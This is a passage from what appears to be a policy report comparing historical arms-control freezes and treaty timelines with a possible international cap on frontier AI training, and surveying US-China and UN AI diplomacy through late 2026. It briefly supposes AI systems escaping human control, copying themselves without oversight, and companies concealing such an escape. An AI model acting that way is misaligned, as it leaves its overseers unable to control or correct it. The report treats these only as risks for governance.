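Talks on a new treaty did not follow. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*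 (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

China has a reason to avoid a nuclear freeze. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A freeze at existing numbers would make that gap permanent, or at least stop China from closing it without the other parties' consent. The American lead in AI is much smaller, at about seven months by the estimate that Finke uses, so China would give up less by freezing AI, though it would still have to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasted.

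### Testing moratoria and the comprehensive test ban

The nuclear testing moratoria of the early 1990s began without negotiation. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin continued it after the Soviet Union broke up. France stopped in April 1992. That autumn Congress passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months, permitted a small number after that, and prohibited them from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the United States never carried out the tests the law allowed. Britain had to stop as well, because it used the American test site in Nevada.

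Formal talks on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. The freeze was incomplete, as China went on testing until July 1996 and France carried out six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996. The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had collapsed once the Soviet Union resumed testing, but this time the United States and Russia kept to the freeze while others tested. The Cold War was over, and American weapons scientists expected to maintain existing warheads with computer models and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

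The negotiators also had a deadline. As part of the deal that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, its members called for a test ban no later than 1996. India blocked the text in Geneva in August 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. States began signing two weeks later, just under five years after Gorbachev's announcement.

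The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

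Much of the verification system already works. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. The case suggests that states can keep a freeze for decades without a binding treaty if they have little wish to resume the activity. It is hard to imagine states having so little wish to resume AI work they had frozen.

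### The interim deal with Iran

The Joint Plan of Action on Iran's nuclear programme comes closest to what supporters of an AI pause hope for. Iran signed it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 24 November 2013, after a decade of diplomacy. American and Iranian officials had prepared much of it in secret talks in Oman.

Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and to dilute or convert its stock of 20 percent material, which is much quicker to turn into bomb fuel. It also agreed not to install more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to halt the main work on a reactor that could have produced plutonium. IAEA inspectors got daily access to the two enrichment plants. In return, Iran received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion. Much of this was Iran's own frozen oil money, which the other governments released in instalments.

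The freeze took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months. The governments aimed to finish a full agreement within a year but missed that deadline and renewed the freeze twice. They concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015, less than twenty months after the interim deal, and it took effect in January 2016.

Neither side could be content with the freeze. The main sanctions on Iran's oil and banks stayed in place, so its economy kept suffering. Iran kept about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and the other governments wanted far fewer. The final agreement cut the number enriching uranium to about 5,000. The interim text had already outlined a deal in which Iran would limit its enrichment programme and accept close inspection in exchange for an end to nuclear sanctions, so the negotiators argued mostly about numbers and dates.

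Inspection caused less delay than it would have elsewhere because the IAEA had worked in Iran since the 1970s and already knew the declared plants. Making the 2015 agreement a political commitment rather than a treaty also saved time, because President Obama did not need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. This also made the agreement easy to leave, and President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

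### Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean

Melting ice has begun to open about 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters around the North Pole. No commercial fleet had fished there by 2015, and scientists knew little about the fish stocks. On 16 July that year, the five countries with coasts on the Arctic Ocean (Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States) declared that they would not let their vessels fish there until there were rules to manage the fishery.

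The declaration was not binding and could not stop ships from other countries. In December 2015 the five therefore opened talks with China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union. The ten parties agreed on a text in November 2017 and signed it in October 2018. It entered into force in June 2021, after China became the last of them to ratify it.

The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement bans commercial fishing in the area for 16 years, then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. Members also run a joint research programme to find out whether fishing could be sustainable. The United States, Russia and China concluded the agreement during years of sanctions and growing rivalry. However, none of them had to stop anything it was already doing, and each would have lost if the others had overfished the area first. States can also track fishing vessels by satellite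 without boarding them.

An AI agreement on the same pattern would ban something that no company can yet do. Governments might find that easier than closing existing projects, but they would have to act before any company came close and define a capability that nobody had seen.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 in July 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Its members promised to reassess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new limits. Supporters could present the halt as temporary while scientists worked out how many whales it was safe to catch.

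The International Whaling Commission accepted its scientists' method for calculating catch limits in 1994 but never used it. Members first wanted to agree on a wider scheme covering inspectors, observers on ships and who would pay for them. They argued about it for more than a decade and reached an impasse in 2006. A broader compromise failed in 2010, and the moratorium on commercial whaling remains in force.

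Behind the technical arguments, members disagreed about the purpose of the moratorium. Japan, Norway and Iceland wanted to resume commercial whaling at a sustainable level. Australia and several other members opposed commercial whaling however healthy the stocks were. Lifting the moratorium requires a three-quarters majority, so its supporters could keep it indefinitely by declining to agree on a replacement.

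The whaling countries avoided the moratorium in other ways. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, so it was not bound, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan killed whales under an exemption for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019. The moratorium has still spared many whales, and people who oppose whaling on principle can reasonably call it a success, but it failed to produce an agreed permanent scheme.

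### What separated the successes from the failures

| Freeze | Full agreement | Time from freeze to signing or adoption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT Interim Agreement, May 1972 | SALT II, June 1979 | 7 years 1 month | Never in force; both sides observed it until 1986 |
| Testing moratoria, from October 1991 | Comprehensive test ban, September 1996 | Just under 5 years | Not in force; most sensors working |
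| Iran interim deal, November 2013 | Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, July 2015 | 1 year 8 months | In effect from January 2016; US left in 2018 |
| Arctic declaration, July 2015 | Fisheries treaty, October 2018 | 3 years 3 months | In force since June 2021 |
| Whaling moratorium, July 1982 | None | – | Moratorium still in force |

Five cases are too few to isolate a single cause, but the clearest difference among them is whether the parties agreed on what the freeze should lead to. The Arctic states all accepted that fishing should wait for science, and the declared aim of the testing talks was a total ban. The interim deal between Iran and the other governments outlined a final one. The whaling commission's members had no such agreement, and the superpowers in 1972 had not settled what would count as equal forces.

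A freeze was also more likely to lead to a full treaty if it covered the part of the activity that was changing. The interim deal with Iran limited enrichment levels, stocks and centrifuges together, which left Iran little room to advance its program in other ways. The SALT freeze limited launchers while engineers worked on warheads and cruise missiles, so negotiators repeatedly had to deal with technology it didn't cover.

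SALT II and the test ban both ran into trouble over ratification in the US Senate after negotiations ended. The Iranian deal avoided a treaty vote but proved easy to abandon. No freeze design would have protected SALT II from the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. A quicker negotiation might have, because the Senate could have voted before then.

Governments could monitor all five freezes mainly with means they already had, so monitoring does not explain why only some of them led to a treaty. They had satellites to watch missile silos and fishing fleets, seismographs to detect nuclear tests, and IAEA inspectors in Iran. Whaling ships and whale meat are hard to hide. None of these freezes had to wait for a new inspectorate, but a cap on AI training would, unless governments were willing to take each other's word at first.

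### How an AI freeze might end

If agreement on what a freeze should lead to matters as much as these cases suggest, an AI freeze would need some account of how it would end. Finke considers how a cap on training computation could end, assuming a cap like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, with the NATO countries and China as members. Finke surveyed past treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that named conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set a duration or specify how a dissatisfied member can leave.

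Finke compares several conditions that could trigger a higher cap:

| Condition | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute whether it has arrived | The risk may be unchanged, and developers can prepare to race on that day |
| A council of experts judges the risk low enough | Measures what the cap is for | Governments may disagree with the experts and resent losing control |
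| No serious incidents with existing AI | Fairly easy to check | Someone could stage an incident, and a good record with weak models says little about stronger ones |
| A single international project takes over frontier development | Removes much of the competition | Needs exceptional cooperation, and any essential member could hold out |

Nobody can yet specify the right safety conditions, so Finke would have a new organisation propose them during the cap's initial five years. The conditions would have to cover AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would then have to agree to them, and if they could not, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

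A member could also withdraw after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Nearly three-quarters of the agreements in a sample of 86 that Finke cites had longer notice periods.

The plan gives members something definite to work on, which the whaling commission lacked, but it leaves the hardest disagreement for the fifth year. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Giving the cap's supporters the power to prolong it would create the whaling problem in reverse, and a country that expected to be trapped might not join. One compromise would be to write a rough outline of the final arrangement into the freeze,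 as negotiators did with Iran, and let the organisation fill in the tests and thresholds.

The five-year date might also do less to force a decision than Finke hopes. Fearon observes that deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves have been largely useless. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their key concessions only when the American president's legal authority to negotiate was about to expire. If everyone in the AI talks expected the two-year extension, they would have little reason to make their best offer before year seven.

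Five years is also a long time to freeze only one input to AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed cap would allow about 240 times as much effective computation by the end of the freeze. That would repeat the mistake of the 1972 Interim Agreement on a larger scale, so the organisation would need the power to lower the cap during the freeze.

A shorter and cruder freeze may be more realistic as a first step. The United States and China could agree not to start building data centres above a certain size for six months or a year, renewable, and monitor each other's building sites by satellite. This would be the nearest equivalent to the freeze on missile silos. It would not be a full pause, because both countries could still train better models on the chips they already had. But they could begin it without inspectors, and at each renewal they could add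 limits on what happens inside the buildings as methods of checking improved.

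## International negotiations on AI up to December 2026

Governments have signed one binding treaty on AI, appointed a UN panel of scientists and agreed on a line of contact between the United States and China. None of these measures limits the development of frontier models, and no government has opened formal talks on such a limit. Because the arms control cases are measured from the start of formal talks to working verification, the comparable period for a cap on frontier AI has not begun.

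### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. A preparatory committee began studying the idea in 2019. Negotiators first met in April 2022 and settled the text in March 2024. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed that day. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, but it had not done so by the end of 2025.

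Members promise to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The hardest argument was about private companies, which the United States and some others did not want the treaty to cover automatically. Under the compromise, each member must apply the rules to its public authorities and their contractors but can choose how to deal with the risks from other companies. National defence is outside the treaty, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Members report to each other on what they have done, but there are no inspections.

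The Council of Europe's AI convention took two years from the first session to a finished text, which is quick for a treaty open to the whole world. But China took no part, and Russia had left the Council by the time negotiators first met. Most of the governments involved already had privacy and discrimination laws that partly met the new duties. The convention shows how fast broadly like-minded states can agree on principles for AI, which is much easier than getting rivals to accept limits.

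### The UN panel and the global dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on AI governance. They then spent eleven months negotiating the terms for the panel and the dialogue, which the General Assembly approved by consensus on 26 August 2025.

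The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. It publishes a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but it is not allowed to tell governments what to do or to cover military uses. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and the panel first met in March. The Assembly had scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, about 21 months after the original promise.

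It took a long time to set up a panel and a conference that have no power over anybody. The United States voted against the panel but could not stop it, because the General Assembly can create such a body by majority. A treaty limiting frontier AI could not work that way, because the United States would not join a treaty it opposed.

The panel could still help later negotiators if scientists from rival countries reached similar conclusions through it, as the ozone modellers did at Würzburg. But the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence the panel would need.

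### Declarations

Governments have been quickest when they only had to endorse a declaration. Britain announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement at Bletchley Park that November recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits.

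The General Assembly also adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States sponsored the first, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China sponsored the second, on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. The two powers were more cautious about declarations on military AI, and neither signed the one from a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

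Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, are the only military use of AI on which governments have held long formal talks. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, set up a formal group of experts in 2016, and adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

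The group works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Governments have disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon, how much control a human must keep and whether existing humanitarian law is enough. The UN Secretary-General called in 2023 for a binding ban by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. Neither the Secretary-General nor the General Assembly could force the main military powers to accept a treaty.

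On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts meet their deadline, they will have a text 15 years after the first decision to hold talks, and states will still have to decide whether to make it binding and perhaps ratify it.

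Since 2013, armies have put more and more autonomy into their drones, so some states now have more to give up. The talks on autonomous weapons may have been especially slow because they require consensus and because the weapons are useful in current wars. A cap on frontier AI would also restrict a technology that is useful in war, but it would not necessarily be subject to a consensus rule, because the United States and China could negotiate the core of it alone.

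### From Geneva to the summits of 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, compared their views of the risks and issued no joint statement. The officials did not meet again before Biden left office. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of policy with no means of verifying compliance.

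The talks resumed only after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, where the two governments agreed on a new round. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that they had announced few details. Concern had risen in both countries since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, argued that talking would help the United States understand China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities in AI. That is a sensible reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose as little as possible, similar to Khrushchev's worry about inspectors.

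According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that Chinese and American officials had discussed AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States. It was the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, so the two governments had in effect started again after Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

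This arrangement puts AI on the same agenda as tariffs, farm exports and rare earths. It lets negotiators trade a concession on one subject for one on another, and it guarantees regular contact between senior officials. But a quarrel over trade could interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

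Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), however, quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi may have been less insistent in private than in public, but Trump also had a reason to play down any difference.

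### The channel for AI incidents

At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts could make relations more stable. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

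The governments used different terms for AI when describing the deal. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, referred only to artificial intelligence. The difference may be only branding, but a treaty would need one term and one definition that both governments accepted.

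Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and their memorandum specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. The plans for the AI channel are much less specific. Berkowitz points out that the governments have not explained which incidents would justify using it or what each would have to tell the other. As of mid-November, nobody had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

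Chinese officials seem to have expected to settle such questions in November. In early October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster published 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, based on conversations with people involved in the talks. A person on the Chinese negotiating side said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems at the next round. The post suggested three subjects:

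- A shared way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The account considered this necessary before the two sides could discuss more complicated rules.
- The terms for reporting incidents: which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if a government failed to report.
- A place for AI in wider diplomacy, with China participating fully and more countries having a say.

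The second item would make the channel similar to the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. An AI version might take longer to write because a company could conceal that a model had escaped its control, whereas other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed what its most advanced models could do.

Describing the American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news story carried by ChinaTechNews. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Exchanging test methods would help prepare for an agreement, because inspectors would need tests that both governments trusted, but it would not oblige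 either government to hold back a model that failed.

### Whether the November round took place

The November round may not have taken place. The White House had promised a meeting "by November", and the Chinese government one in November, but neither government appears to have published any result or announced that its officials met. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due that month.

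The governments may have treated the Shenzhen summit on 19 November as the occasion for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had linked the dialogue to Shenzhen in advance, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. Officials may also have met without publicity, or the round may have been delayed. Whichever happened, there is no sign that the two sides have agreed on how the incident channel would work.

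A delay of a few weeks would not matter much on its own, but the dialogue has had at most two rounds since May and has no published timetable beyond November.

Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would bring the talks closer to regulation, which the American government has been resisting.

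### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi both spoke about AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump told the other leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully. He then rejected regulation that would control or stifle it.

Reports of that sentence differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". In the first version he rejects rules made by international bodies, and in the second he rejects strict rules from anyone. A binding cap on AI training would be unacceptable under either version.

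On the same day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September he had expected no guardrails. His two statements in Shenzhen are compatible if he would accept a loose understanding with China but not global rules. That reading fits his government's vote against the UN panel and its agreement to the incident channel.

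The Chinese account of the meeting is more cautious. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. According to the foreign ministry's summary, Trump also called for cooperation, but the summary mentions no agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. So the only evidence for an agreement on guardrails is Trump's description.

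China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with the United States would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He presented the American talks as one channel among several. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there.

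These positions suit China's interests. Developing countries have a majority at the UN, and many of them want access to AI more than limits on it. A UN process would also give China a say over technology in which American companies lead. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) quotes another spokeswoman objecting to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI when asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. The same day, the United States announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

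China supports global rules but might not accept a cap on its own models. In 2018, it said it favoured banning the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. In Shenzhen, Xi also urged APEC members to adopt AI more widely and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation, including work on digital technology. American officials have not proposed a binding limit, so nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how China would respond to one.

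### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" for AI, meaning uses or behaviours that would be prohibited everywhere. They left governments to decide which red lines to set but gave examples, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons or allowing systems to copy themselves without human control. They wanted the prohibitions in operation by the same deadline, with strong enforcement.

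By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on such a list. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons comes closest to one of the examples, but it predates the call and has no enforcement. The decision on autonomous weapons only starts the drafting of rules. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could announce something more there, but they could not bring an enforced international prohibition into effect before the year ends.

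The deadline allowed 15 months, too little time to negotiate and enforce a treaty but enough for a short political declaration. Governments had produced the Bletchley statement in about five months, and the two leading powers had already stated their agreement on nuclear command. Governments' failure to produce even a declaration suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle.

### What governments agreed on quickly

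| Process | Start | Result by early December 2026 | Time to that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks after the Beijing summit | May 2026 | Incident channel agreed in September, details unsettled | 4 months |
| Bletchley summit | June 2023 | Declaration in November 2023 | 5 months |
| First US–China talks | November 2023 | One meeting, in May 2024 | 6 months |
| UN scientific panel | September 2024 | Members appointed in February 2026 | 1 year 5 months |
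| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 | Signed in September 2024; not in force at the end of 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Decision to develop rules in November 2026 | 13 years |
| Binding cap on frontier AI | Not begun | None | – |

Declarations and channels took only months because presidents and ministers could approve them without a legislature's consent, and because they didn't require anyone to stop doing anything. The same features make them easy to drop. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American government changed, and the present channel depends heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi.

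The quick agreements could still be a step toward binding limits. A working incident channel and an exchange of test methods would complete part of the first stage on Scher and colleagues' hypothetical path to a treaty. As of early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to the channel but not on how to use it, and Trump still opposed the kind of rules they would have to negotiate in the later stages.

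## The cases compared, and estimates for an AI agreement

Since talks on a cap on frontier AI have not begun, any estimate of how long they would take has to rest on other agreements. Seven of the cases are complete enough to compare, in years:

| Agreement | First proposal to signature | Formal talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Formal talks to working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
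| IAEA statute | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | At least 7 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 8.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 6.5 (Finland) to 11.5 (Euratom) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | None after 57 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24.4 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 17.5 |
| Montreal Protocol | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 (members' own reports only) |
| Comprehensive test ban | 41.3 | 2.7 | Not in force after 30 years | Most sensors working, no inspections |

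Five of the seven agreements went from formal talks to signature in less than three years, and the median was 2.8 years. Some starting dates are debatable. The Montreal Protocol took 5.7 years if the talks on its framework convention are included, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 8.8 years if the count starts from the 1984 mandate to write a treaty. Neither choice changes the median by more than about a month.

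Verification took much longer. The median time from formal talks to working verification is seven years if the biological convention and the comprehensive test ban are counted as the slowest cases. It rises to eleven and a half years if the end point is Euratom's inspection agreement instead of Finland's. None of the three agreements that depended on new inspection systems had working verification in under six and a half years. Daily inspections under the interim deal with Iran started within two months of signature, but the IAEA was already working there.

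### Where the years went

In most of these cases, one government held a position that ruled out agreement. After that government changed its position, the time needed to complete the text depended heavily on what the text had to contain.

| Change of position | Complete text | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev endorses a limited test ban, July 1963 | July 1963 | 3 weeks |
| European Community accepts cuts in CFCs, April 1987 | September 1987 | 5 months |
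| Soviet Union accepts a separate biological ban, March 1971 | September 1971 | 6 months |
| United States starts talks that leave out the NATO nuclear fleet, September 1966 | January 1968 | 1 year 4 months |
| Soviet Union accepts chemical inspections on demand, August 1987 | September 1992 | 5 years 1 month |

The three texts that were negotiated fastest did not provide for international inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for them but left the terms to be settled later. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention included a full inspection system, which was one of the reasons its negotiators needed five years.

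The fast agreements also demanded little of their members, and two or three governments usually settled the core, often from an existing draft. The slow ones involved weapons that armies wanted to keep or inspectors whom a rival regarded as spies. Having many parties did not always cause delay. The conventions that followed Chernobyl had many parties but were negotiated quickly because they were undemanding.

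### What larger samples show

Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, but political scientists have studied larger sets of agreements. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a database of 170 agreements that records how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, then used data on 168 agreements to test possible causes of delay, including the number of parties and the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations.

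The clearest result was that talks on security took longer when an international organisation made the first proposal, while talks on other subjects went faster. The UN Environment Programme's role in the ozone negotiations fits the finding on non-security talks. If the security finding holds for AI, China's preference for the UN as the main channel could slow a treaty down, at least if UN officials wrote the opening draft. But the correlation may instead arise because governments leave a security problem to an international organisation when they have already failed to solve it themselves.

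Economists have better data on trade negotiations. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The average negotiation lasted 28 months from the announcement of talks to a deal, though a few took about a decade.

Their model estimates the hazard rate, here the chance that talks will conclude in the next short period if they have not concluded already. It has the form

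*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(Σ *β*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

where *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate that varies with the time already spent, each *x* is a feature of the negotiation, and each *β* measures how strongly that feature matters. A negative *β* means slower talks. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parties was −0.642, so doubling the number multiplies the rate by 2 to the power −0.642, or 0.64. At any given moment, talks among ten countries are only about 36 percent as likely to conclude as talks between two. Having members from different regions of the world roughly halves the rate. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner, but population and the amount of trade between the partners made no measurable difference.

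Talks between the United States and China alone would benefit from having only two parties but be hindered by spanning two regions. The trade results offer little further guidance, because countries don't fear that a partner will use a tariff agreement to prepare a surprise attack.

Moser and Rose also list the rounds of world trade talks. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. Even here, the length of a round did not depend only on the number of participants. The Dillon Round of 1960 to 1962 had only three more than the first but took 22 months.

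### Guest's estimate of four years

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to AI training. Under this agreement, they would ban training runs likely to produce powerful systems that humans could not control. They would also verify each other's compliance and keep AI chips from countries outside the deal.

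Guest counts the time from what he calls a risk awareness moment, when concern about extreme risks from AI becomes high enough among the relevant people to make extreme measures possible. He thought the agreement would require such a moment among policymakers, and probably among the public too, in at least one of the two countries.

He began with five reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate how long a new one will take.

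| Reference class | Weight | Mean (years) | What the mean measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms agreements | 10% | 3.4 | Formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Formal talks to signature |
| IAEA safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the agreement's entry into force |
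| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is

(0.10 × 3.4) + (0.20 × 3.9) + (0.20 × 9.4) + (0.20 × 2.9) + (0.30 × 3.2) = 4.54 years.

Guest lowered this to four years, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He kept the adjustment small because even frightened leaders might want to keep their options open while they learned more about the danger. He also thought there was a 70 percent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force or governments would mostly follow it informally.

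The safeguards class has 20 percent of the weight but accounts for 1.88 years, or about 41 percent, of the 4.54-year weighted average. Excluding it and reweighting the remaining classes lowers the average to about 3.3 years (2.66 ÷ 0.80).

There is good reason to leave out the safeguards agreements when estimating how long governments would take to sign, because countries concluded them only after joining the main treaty. But they are the only class of agreements with data on any of the wait for inspection. Signing and safeguards happen in sequence, so it makes more sense to add their times than to average them. Adding the 9.4 years for safeguards to the 3.3 for signing gives 12.7 years, close to the 11.5 that the Euratom countries took. An AI treaty that included its inspection terms might take less time in total, but it would probably take more than 3.3 years to sign.

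### How far to trust it

All five classes contain only agreements that governments concluded, but someone starting a negotiation cannot know whether it will succeed. In *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) found that 46 percent of the trade negotiations that the United States and Canada had started since 1980 failed. Added together, the failed negotiations lasted at least 161 years. Failed arms control talks are harder to count, but talks between rivals probably fail at least as often as talks between trading partners.

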